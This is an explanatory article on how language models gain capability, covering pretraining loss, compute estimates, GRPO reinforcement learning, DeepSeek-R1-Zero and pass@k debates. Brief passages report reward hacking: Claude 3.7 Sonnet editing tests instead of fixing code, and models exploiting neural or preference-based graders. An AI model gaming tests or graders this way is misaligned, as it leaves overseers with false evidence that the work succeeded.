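# Reinforcement learning rollouts and inference-time compute as sources of capability gains in language models

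## Training, running and measuring a language model

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Developers build one by adjusting billions of numbers until its predictions fit a very large body of writing. People then supply the start of a text, such as a question or some code, and the program writes the rest. For several years these models improved mainly because developers trained larger ones on more text. Since late 2024 much of the improvement has come from reinforcement learning and inference-time compute. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and further training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each complete, scored attempt is a *rollout*. *Inference-time compute* is the computation that a trained model uses to produce an answer, for example by writing out pages of reasoning first.

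Reinforcement learning rollouts and inference-time compute don't fit neatly into researchers' accounts of why AI improves. Understanding why requires some knowledge of how developers train, run and measure a model.

### Pretraining and its loss

A language model processes and produces text as *tokens*, which are short words or fragments of words. Its *parameters* are the numbers that training adjusts. In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage, the model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that came next. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a *base model*. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes pretraining as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor.

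*Pretraining loss* measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and its loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to that word. The pretraining loss is the average of these losses over all tokens. For example, if a model assigned probabilities of one half and one quarter to two tokens, the losses would be 0.69 and 1.39, with an average of 1.04. The exponential of the average loss is the *perplexity*. In this example it is about 2.8, meaning the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

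In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its own models on a fixed set of text from its codebase, as Cotra and Denain explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 (a perplexity of roughly 2.7) and GPT-4 about 0.91 (roughly 2.5), according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a summary of Pachocki's post. Losses from different laboratories are harder to compare because, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, test sets differ, and so do tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces leaves fewer but harder predictions, which raises the average loss even if the model is no worse.

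Loss, the standard measure of a base model, helps forecast how strong the model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. According to overfeed.news' summary of Pachocki, a *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, does not reduce the loss either. Loss therefore does not measure the gains from these two newer sources of improvement.

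### One model from start to finish

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because its developers released the data, code and intermediate versions from every stage. The following account of the larger version, which has 32 billion parameters, comes from *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). The hardware is Nvidia's H100, a specialised processor (GPU).

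| Stage | What the model trains on | Time and hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text | 9.5 days on 512 GPUs, then 35 days on 1,024 |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens per run of selected text, with many mathematics, code and question-answering tasks | About 1.5 days, two parallel runs on 512 GPUs each |
| Long-context extension | 100 billion tokens, including many long documents | About 1 day on 1,024 GPUs |
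| Supervised fine-tuning | Worked examples with the reasoning written out | About 2 days, four trial runs on 256 GPUs each |
| Preference tuning | Pairs of a better and a worse answer | About 18 hours per set of trial runs, 64 GPUs each, spread over several days |
| Reinforcement learning | The model's own rollouts | About 5 days |

The first three stages produce the base model, and the later stages are *post-training*. The whole sequence took about 56 days and would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Ettinger and colleagues later continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. The two phases are less distinct than they appear in the table, because the midtraining text also included instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for post-training.

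The team made two kinds of finished model from the same base. Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly, while Olmo 3 Think is a *reasoning model*, trained by reinforcement learning to use a long chain of thought. On MATH, a mathematics benchmark (a standard set of test questions), the 32-billion-parameter base model scored 43.8 and Olmo 3.1 Think scored 96.2. Both models come from the same pretraining run, but the team used different test suites for base and finished models, so the 52-point gap is only a rough measure of the improvement.

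According to Raschka, pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training gives the model access to it, and the harness, the software that connects the model to tools, lets the model apply it. Whether post-training does more than give access is disputed.

Running a trained model is called *inference*. The model produces one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. It generates rollouts the same way, but during training. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured the cost of each stage of Olmo 3. They call the system that generates the rollouts "functionally identical" to one that serves users on a large scale. The reasoning models' rollouts averaged over 10,000 tokens, with a maximum of 32,768.

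### Counting the compute

Researchers measure compute in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. Two rules of thumb cover most cases:

- training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters × generated tokens

*CWM* (2025), the technical report on an open model for writing code, derives a figure of about 6 operations per parameter for each training token. The forward pass through the model takes 2, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which finds how each parameter and each intermediate value contributed to the error, takes about twice as many, adding 4.

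For Olmo 3's pretraining, the first rule gives 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion, or about 1.06 × 10^24 operations. Leading models take more to train. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most Claude models released in 2026 took under 10^26 operations to train, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

The second rule gives 64 billion operations for each token the same model writes. A direct answer of 200 tokens takes about 1.3 × 10^13 operations, and an answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes fifty times as many. It would take about 1.65 billion of the long answers to match the computation used in the pretraining run. Long reasoning for a single user therefore requires very little computation compared with training, but the total is significant for a company with many millions of users.

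Both rules leave out most of the computation for attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the ones before it. This computation grows with the length of the text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) treats it as minor when the text has fewer tokens than about twelve times the model's width (the number of values the model keeps for each token), but a very long chain of thought can approach that length.

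The rules also count only arithmetic, which is a poor guide to machine time when a model is generating text. During reinforcement learning, Olmo 3 32B Think trained on about 18.7 billion tokens. By the two rules, generating that many tokens and then training on them takes about 4.8 × 10^21 operations, less than 0.5% of the pretraining figure. But Morrison and colleagues measured roughly 97,000 GPU-hours for preference tuning and reinforcement learning together, which is 9% of the approximately 1.05 million for pretraining. Discarded rollouts may explain part of the difference. A larger part probably arises because a GPU does much less arithmetic per second when generating one token at a time than when training on whole passages at once. The GPUs assigned to training were also idle about 75% of the time while waiting for rollouts.

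### Why the axis is logarithmic

Charts of AI progress nearly always show training compute on a logarithmic scale, where each step along the axis multiplies compute by ten. One reason is that training compute varies so widely between models. When Ettinger and colleagues chose benchmarks for Olmo 3, they compared models trained with 10^18 to 10^25 operations. On a linear axis, every model below 10^23 would sit in the leftmost hundredth of the chart.

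Logarithmic axes also suit the way models improve. Loss has a floor, which *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) calls the irreducible loss of language, because no model can always predict the next word. Each time compute is multiplied by a given factor, the gap between a model's loss and this floor shrinks by a roughly constant fraction. In an invented example, a model trained with 10^22 operations has a loss 1.00 above the floor, and each tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of the gap. The gap is then 0.80 at 10^23 operations and 0.64 at 10^24. The second step takes ten times as much compute as the first and reduces the loss slightly less. On a logarithmic axis the two steps have the same width, and the diminishing returns appear as a gentle, nearly straight slope.

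Benchmark scores follow a similar pattern less reliably. Small models often score no better than chance, and mistakes in the answer key limit the scores of large ones. Between these extremes, scores tend to rise by a fairly steady number of points per tenfold increase. Ettinger and colleagues therefore measured how well small models predict the correct answer, per byte of text. Measuring per byte also removes the effect of differences between tokenizers.

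### Compute, data and algorithms

In the traditional account, a developer can improve a model by using more compute, using more or better data, or finding better algorithms. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, list these as the inputs whose growth earlier researchers had tracked. A bigger cluster of processors provides more compute, and a better-filtered collection of web pages provides better data. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is an example of a better algorithm.

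The headings overlap. Because training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, training a model of the same size on more data also takes more compute. Researchers deal with this by holding compute fixed and examining what else changed. In 2022, a team at DeepMind used its Chinchilla model to show that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text. Although the remedy was more data, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, counted it as an algorithmic innovation in a 2026 newsletter because it gave better results for the same compute.

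The same newsletter uses the term *software progress* instead of the more common "algorithmic progress" for the fall over time in the training compute needed for a given ability, whether it comes from better algorithms or better data. "Algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer if, as Epoch AI suspects, most of the gain comes from data.

### Effective compute and compute-equivalent gain

To compare a better algorithm with a larger budget, researchers convert both into training compute. Davidson and colleagues define the *compute-equivalent gain* of a method in four steps:

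1. Train a model as efficiently as possible with compute C, without the method, and measure its performance.
2. Do the same with compute C and the method.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that would reach the second result without the method.
4. Divide C′ by C.

*Effective compute* is the actual training compute multiplied by the gain. Suppose a benchmark score rises 10 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, and a new method adds 10 points to a model trained with 10^24 operations. Without the method, the developer would have needed 10^25 operations to reach the same score, so the gain is 10× and the model's effective compute is 10^25 operations. In general, if the score rises b points per tenfold increase and the method adds d points, the gain is 10^(d/b). At the rate in this example, adding 5 points would be a gain of about 3.2×, and adding 20 points would be a gain of 100×.

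Few people can afford to train the comparison models, and Davidson and colleagues worked from published results. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that can use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute. The gain on those benchmarks is therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold.

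Because of the exponent, the measure is sensitive to how quickly scores rise with compute. If the invented benchmark rose by 5 points per tenfold increase instead of 10, the same 10-point improvement would count as 100×. Close to a benchmark's ceiling, where extra compute adds almost nothing, even a small improvement counts as a very large gain. The result also depends on the test. Davidson and colleagues put InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained on human preferences, at more than 3,900× for following instructions and at no gain on many other language benchmarks. The gain can also change with scale. Epoch AI cites an experiment in which the transformer's advantage over an older design grew from 6.3× at 10^15 operations to 26× at 3 × 10^16.

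*Distillation* trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger one (the teacher). A smaller student shows a large gain because the usual count omits the compute that went into its teacher. Epoch AI acknowledges that the definition of effective compute partly fails here, since distillation reduces the compute needed for an existing level of ability but doesn't raise the highest level the most advanced developers can reach.

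### Where a rollout belongs

Rollouts are central to how developers build models, and they are hard to classify as compute, data or algorithm because they involve all three. Generating them uses compute, and took 87% of the energy of Olmo 3 32B Think's preference tuning and reinforcement learning. Rollouts are also training data, which the model produces during the run. They exist only because of the reinforcement-learning algorithm, which has the model make attempts and learns from their scores.

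Much recent progress may depend on how developers allocate compute. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5's larger size, the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models.

Longer thinking is even harder to classify, because it can raise a score while parameters, training data and training compute all stay the same. Davidson and colleagues estimated that prompting a model to reason step by step was worth more than a 9× increase in training compute on many benchmarks, with no extra training and about ten times as much compute for inference. If a model scores 50 on the invented benchmark when it answers at once and 60 after a long chain of thought, the same model has ten times as much effective compute when measured by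 the second score as by the first.

Which category does the benefit of a rollout belong to? And how should an estimate of progress account for a gain that appears only when the user lets the model think for longer?

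## How reinforcement learning turns rollouts into training

A rollout's score comes from an *environment*, which consists of a task, any tools the model may use, and a grader. For a mathematics problem, the environment may be just the question and a program that compares the model's final answer with the correct one. For a programming task, it may include a copy of faulty software, a computer on which the model can run commands, and a set of tests.

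A *verifiable reward* is a score that a program can compute, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Building a reliable grader can still take work. The Chinese company DeepSeek wanted to use thousands of programming-contest problems whose official tests were not public. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the company had an earlier model write programs that generate tests, then discarded tests that correct solutions failed and kept those that exposed faulty solutions. The company left mathematical proofs out of the training tasks because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct.

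Errors in a grader matter because training leads the model to do more of whatever the grader rewards. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes edited the tests instead of fixing the code. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

### One training step

DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), and it became one of the most common methods for training reasoning models. "Policy" is the usual term for the model in training. One step works as follows:

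1. Sample a batch of tasks.
2. Have the current model generate a group of G rollouts for each task. The model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the attempts differ.
3. Run the grader on every rollout to get the rewards r_1 to r_G.
4. Compute each rollout's *advantage*, which is the number of standard deviations by which its reward is above or below the group's average.
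5. Adjust the parameters so that rollouts with positive advantages become more likely and rollouts with negative advantages become less likely.

The updated model then generates the rollouts for the next step. In symbols, the advantage A_i of rollout i, and the quantity J that the update tries to increase, are:

- A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)
- J = average over the group of min(ρ_i × A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_i) − β × D_KL

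Here ρ_i is the probability the model now gives to rollout i, divided by the probability it gave when it generated the rollout. This ratio starts at 1, and the update raises it for good rollouts and lowers it for bad ones. The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Together with the minimum, it removes the incentive to push a rollout's probability further once the ratio has left that range. This stops a single batch from changing the model too much. *DeepSeekMath* applies the same formula to each token separately.

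D_KL measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving. Some developers leave this term out, as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does. Cheng, Xie and colleagues found in *IsoCompute Playbook* that training on hard problems was most stable when they left out both this term and a related one that keeps the model's outputs varied.

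Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, because the grader scores only the outcome. If a successful rollout contains a pointless detour, the update makes the detour more likely along with the step that solved the problem. Over many rollouts this effect tends to average out, since pointless detours also appear in failed rollouts.

An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), is meant to be more precise because it trains a second network, usually about as large as the first, to predict the final reward from a partial answer. Guo and colleagues note that this prediction is especially difficult with a long chain of thought, because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote early on. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves the memory and computation that the second network would need.

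### Calculating the advantages

Suppose a model makes 8 attempts at a problem and 2 are correct. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each incorrect one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The advantages in a group always add up to zero. The rarer outcome gets the larger advantage:

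| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct rollout | Advantage of each incorrect rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

If all 8 rollouts succeed or all 8 fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The software adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. The model learns nothing from the rewards of these rollouts, though the developer still pays to generate them.

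This happens often with hard tasks. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, all 8 attempts will fail in 92% of groups. With 64 attempts, the figure falls to 53%. If the model succeeds 50% of the time, fewer than 1% of groups of 8 have identical rewards. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, sampled 8 attempts at each of 100 problems of mixed difficulty and found that only 73 had both successes and failures.

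Developers therefore look for tasks the model sometimes solves, and they need harder ones as it improves. Some also remove groups of rollouts with identical rewards from each batch. Cheng and colleagues found that larger groups helped on hard problems mainly because they were more likely to include a rare success.

### What a step costs

In an invented example, a developer trains a model on 512 tasks per step, with 16 rollouts per task and an average of 10,000 tokens per rollout. The model has 30 billion *active* parameters, meaning the parameters it uses for any one token, which in many large models are only a fraction of the total. The batch of 8,192 rollouts is realistic, since *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) gives about 8,000 rollouts per step as typical for a model with 32 billion parameters.

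The step produces 8,192 rollouts and about 82 million tokens. By the rules of thumb for inference and training compute, its cost is:

- generation: 2 × 30 billion × 82 million ≈ 4.9 × 10^18 operations
- update: 6 × 30 billion × 82 million ≈ 1.5 × 10^19 operations
- total: about 2 × 10^19 operations

A thousand such steps would take 2 × 10^22 operations, about 2% of the computation in Olmo 3's pretraining. If the developer keeps the D_KL penalty, the reference model must also process every rollout, which adds roughly 5 × 10^18 operations per step.

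The update accounts for three quarters of the arithmetic in this example, but generation usually takes up most of a step's time. *TAILROLL* (2026) measured a run with rollouts of up to 16,000 tokens, in which generation took 1,946 of the 3,135 seconds in a step (62%). *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026) reports shares between 64% and 82%, rising with the maximum length.

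Generating rollouts is slow partly because the GPU has to read the model's parameters from memory for each new token, and reading them takes longer than the arithmetic that follows. *SortedRL* (2026) identifies memory speed as the main limit on generation. During the update, the rollouts are already complete, so the GPU can process thousands of tokens each time it reads the parameters.

Generating many rollouts at once helps because they can share each reading of the parameters. But rollouts vary greatly in length. In one run that *EfficientRollout* (2026) measured, half of the rollouts finished within 13 seconds and 99% within 30 seconds, while the last took about 88 seconds. For most of that time, a few rollouts occupied hardware that could have handled many more. A developer can begin other work before the last rollouts finish, but the model then trains on some rollouts from an outdated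 version of itself, which can reduce its accuracy.

### How much information a reward contains

A right-or-wrong reward answers one yes-or-no question, so it contains at most one bit of information. It contains less when the outcome is easy to predict. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information per rollout is:

- −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p) bits

This is 1 bit at a success rate of 50%, 0.81 bits at 25%, and 0.08 bits at 1%. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses the formula in *bits per sample* to argue that reinforcement learning can do little until pretraining has given the model a reasonable chance of success.

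Pretraining provides a signal at every token. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that a token provides at most 16 bits of information at the start of pretraining and about 3 bits for most of it. The figure depends on the text. For example, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 on OpenAI's code is equivalent to 1.3 bits per token.

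In the example above, 82 million tokens of rollouts yield at most 8,192 bits of reward. The same number of pretraining tokens, at 3 bits each, would provide about 250 million bits, or 30,000 times as many. For agents that write a million tokens per attempt, Ord estimates the ratio at around a million.

These figures are an upper limit on how much a model can learn from right-or-wrong rewards. No algorithm could use 8,192 bits to give a model a large store of new facts. But the figures don't show how much a model improves per unit of compute. Ord acknowledges that a model may fail to absorb much of the information available in pretraining, and that some of it is of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty website comment. By contrast, whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task.

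*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) offers an explanation, which it labels as speculative, for why reinforcement learning often produces large gains within a few hundred steps, and sometimes noticeable ones within ten. It suggests that most of the information in pretraining is irrelevant to any given task and acts as noise, while the single bit from a reward concerns exactly what the developer wants to improve.

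Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* supports the idea that reinforcement learning needs to store very little. It froze the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model and trained an add-on with only 3 million. On mathematics problems, the model with the add-on performed as well as one whose parameters had all been trained. The run used about 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each, so the rewards contained at most 320,000 bits, far fewer than the number of parameters in the add-on.

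### The link to imitation

Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward is closely related to a simpler method, in which the developer collects a model's successful outputs and trains the model to imitate them. The connection follows from the mathematics of the update:

1. The aim is to increase the average reward, which is the sum over all possible rollouts of each one's probability times its reward.
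2. The gradient of this sum (the direction in which it rises fastest) equals the average, over rollouts the model generates, of the reward times the gradient of the rollout's log-probability.
3. If a success earns 1 and a failure earns 0, every failure contributes zero. Only the gradients of the successful rollouts remain.
4. The log-probability of a rollout is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Increasing it is the same as reducing the loss on those tokens, as in pretraining.

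When failures carry no penalty, the update is ordinary training on the model's own successes. The two are exactly equivalent only while the rollouts come from the current version of the model.

This method has several forms. In *rejection sampling*, the developer samples many outputs, keeps the correct ones and trains on them. *Expert iteration* repeats the cycle with the improved model. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) explains that STaR, published in 2022, applied the idea to chains of thought. STaR generates one attempt per problem and returns to the original model before each round of training. For difficult problems, it includes the answer in the prompt and has the model write reasoning that leads to that answer.

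Training a model to imitate its own accepted rollouts gives it no more information than a reward does, even though imitation provides a signal at every token. The model's own text contains nothing new to it. If a developer trained the model on a large enough sample of its own unfiltered rollouts, the average update would be zero. The only new information is whether the grader accepted each rollout, which is the same single bit that the reward provides.

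Unlike filtered imitation, GRPO also learns from failures. When 2 of 8 rollouts are correct, filtered imitation trains on those 2 and discards the rest, while GRPO also makes the 6 failures less likely. Subtracting the group's average reward leaves the average direction of the update almost unchanged, for the same reason that the updates from unfiltered imitation cancel out. But it reduces random variation, so the update from a batch of a given size is more reliably in the right direction.

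Failures also make training less stable. Training can raise the log-probability of a successful rollout only to 0 (a probability of 1), but it can lower that of a failed rollout without limit. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes how this can ruin a model and how removing the failures prevents it.

GRPO also generates fresh rollouts as the model changes, whereas the simplest form of rejection sampling uses a fixed pool from the base model. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) points out that a model can overfit to a fixed pool, and that an improved model produces more successes from the same number of attempts.

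Chaudhry compared the methods on a synthetic counting task, using a base model with 4 billion parameters that scored 67.3%. Imitating a single pool of the model's successes produced scores between 66% and 70%, depending on the training problems, while GRPO reached between 74% and 79%. On the problems that the base model sometimes solved, GRPO led by 10.9 points. Repeating the imitation with new successes from the improving model, for three rounds in total, closed about 30% of that gap.

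Imitation did much better in the experiments by Xiong and colleagues, who sampled from the current model at every iteration. Before training, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 23.6% on three mathematics benchmarks. Imitation raised this to 52.3%, or 56.1% with GRPO-style clipping and a correction for outdated rollouts. GRPO raised it to 56.3%. Accuracy rose faster with imitation at first, but imitation soon made the model's outputs less varied, and GRPO overtook it.

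Fresh sampling probably explains much of the difference between the two results. Chaudhry's repeated imitation used 3 sets of rollouts, while GRPO used 300. But the experiments also used different models and tasks, so they don't give a reliable estimate of how much the failures contribute.

Developers combine reinforcement learning with training on filtered rollouts. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a model for agents that act in the physical world. The developers first trained the model with reinforcement learning, then filtered its rollouts to get about a million examples. They trained a fresh copy of the pretrained model on these examples and began a second stage of reinforcement learning from that copy.

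### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024 but did not publish its training details. In January 2025, DeepSeek was the first to show openly that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards could turn a base model into a strong reasoning model without any worked examples. *Nature* published the work that September.

Guo and colleagues began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. They skipped supervised fine-tuning and used a short template that asked for reasoning followed by an answer. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct and whether the model put its reasoning between the required markers. The team did not use neural networks to grade reasoning tasks because they had found that models learned to exploit such graders during long training runs.

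Each training step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question. Over 10,400 steps, this came to about 5.3 million rollouts. To save time, the team generated 8,192 rollouts at once and divided them among 16 updates.

The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. The model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%. Both 77.9% and 86.7% are well above the average score of human competitors.

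The responses grew steadily to thousands of tokens, although the reward did not favour length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. At step 8,200 the team doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and average length jumped. Longer thinking may therefore account for part of the improvement.

DeepSeek reported that the run took 512 Nvidia H800 GPUs about 198 hours. At a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, it cost $202,000. That excludes the cost of training the base model and of preparatory experiments on a smaller model. If we assume for illustration that the average rollout was 8,000 tokens long, generation and training together took about 1.3 × 10^22 operations. Pretraining the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly 260 times as many.

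The 5.3 million rewards for correct answers contained at most 5.3 million bits of information, less than a megabyte. Thinking Machines predicts that a small add-on to the model would be enough to reproduce the result.

Before reinforcement learning, the model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers that OpenAI's models had written. Guo and colleagues believe this material enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

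DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To train the finished product, DeepSeek-R1, the team alternated between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning and added a reward for keeping to one language. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, only slightly higher than R1-Zero, but was much better at following instructions.

### Tools, longer tasks and other graders

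DeepSeek-R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator. Its developers also did little reinforcement learning on software engineering, because each attempt took too long to evaluate. Later work applied reinforcement learning to both tool use and software engineering.

The same basic method works when the model uses tools. The rollout then contains the model's text, its tool calls and the results they return, and the grader still scores the outcome. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* trains a model this way to use tools while solving mathematics problems, with a simple program to check the answers.

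Long tasks are harder to train on. According to Patel and AJ, tasks that involve operating a computer can last for hours, and the browsers and simulated machines have to keep working throughout. *SortedRL* predicts that generation will take an even larger share of training time as agents interact over more rounds. A base model may also fail nearly every attempt at a long task, leaving the algorithm few or no successes to reinforce. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* gives this problem as one reason midtraining is becoming more important. In midtraining, developers train the model on examples of similar behaviour before reinforcement learning, so that some of its rollouts succeed.

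For work such as writing or giving advice, no program can check whether an answer is right. Developers can instead train a *reward model*, a neural network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. *BatchGen* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses such preferences, as a standard stage of training. Developers can also have a language model score each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Patel and AJ report that Alibaba used language models as judges when training Qwen 3. OpenAI had more than 260 physicians write rubrics for a healthcare benchmark, and developers can use the same kind of grader to provide rewards in training.

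Such graders are easier to exploit than a test of correctness. In the last stage of training DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues used preference-based rewards for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking. In one of DeepSeek's experiments, the score from a reward model kept rising while the trained model got worse at programming contests.

A score from a detailed rubric can in principle provide more than one bit per rollout, since it distinguishes degrees of success. Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it.

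## Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

Researchers disagree about how to interpret gains like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's on the AIME. Someone who says that reinforcement learning improved a model's reasoning could be making any of three claims:

- The model succeeds more often at problems it could already sometimes solve.
- The model can combine skills it already had in ways that it couldn't before.
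- The model produces solutions that the base model would never have reached.

A language model gives almost every sequence of tokens some probability, however small, so a base model with unlimited attempts would eventually write any solution. In practice, researchers therefore test whether it can solve a problem within a fixed number of attempts, not whether it could ever solve it.

### Success over many attempts

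The usual measure is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@128 of 72%.

Since p is unknown, researchers sample n attempts (at least k), count the number c that are correct, and compute:

- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

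C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only failures. With 10 attempts, 2 of them correct, and k = 5, the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. The simpler formula gives 0.67 when we use the observed success rate of 20%. Its estimates are too low on average, while the formula with C is unbiased. A model's pass@k on a benchmark is the average of the estimates for all the problems.

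Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. In a hypothetical example, a base model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After training, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. Its average pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%, but its average pass@256 falls from over 99% to 50%.

### The evidence that training adds only reliability

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models by comparing them before and after reinforcement learning, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion on six mathematics benchmarks. They ran similar comparisons on programming and on mathematics problems with pictures, mostly using trained models that other groups had released.

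The trained models scored higher than the base models at k = 1, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9% at k = 128. Two trained models that began almost 30 points ahead of their base models on the 2024 AIME also lost their lead.

Yue and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model themselves and tested it at intervals. The table gives its scores on competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection:

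| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

After step 150, pass@1 on new problems hardly improved, while pass@256 kept falling.

Nearly all the problems the trained models solved were also ones their base models could solve. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and its base model had failed on only one of them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for a smaller Qwen model. After training, the model solved 29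 school-level problems that the base model's single most likely answer had got wrong, but the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

By contrast, a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning kept scoring well above its base model as k increased. Yue and colleagues concluded that distillation can teach a model new reasoning patterns, whereas reinforcement learning is confined to what the base model can already produce.

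Their conclusion depends on three assumptions:

1. A base model that gives the right answer at least once in k attempts is able to solve the problem.
2. The trained models they tested show what reinforcement learning can do.
3. The benchmarks would reveal new abilities if training had created any.

Critics have challenged all three.

### Right answers from bad reasoning

A correct answer is weak evidence of ability when it is easy to guess. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that made 1,024 random guesses at a problem would have a 64% chance of being right at least once.

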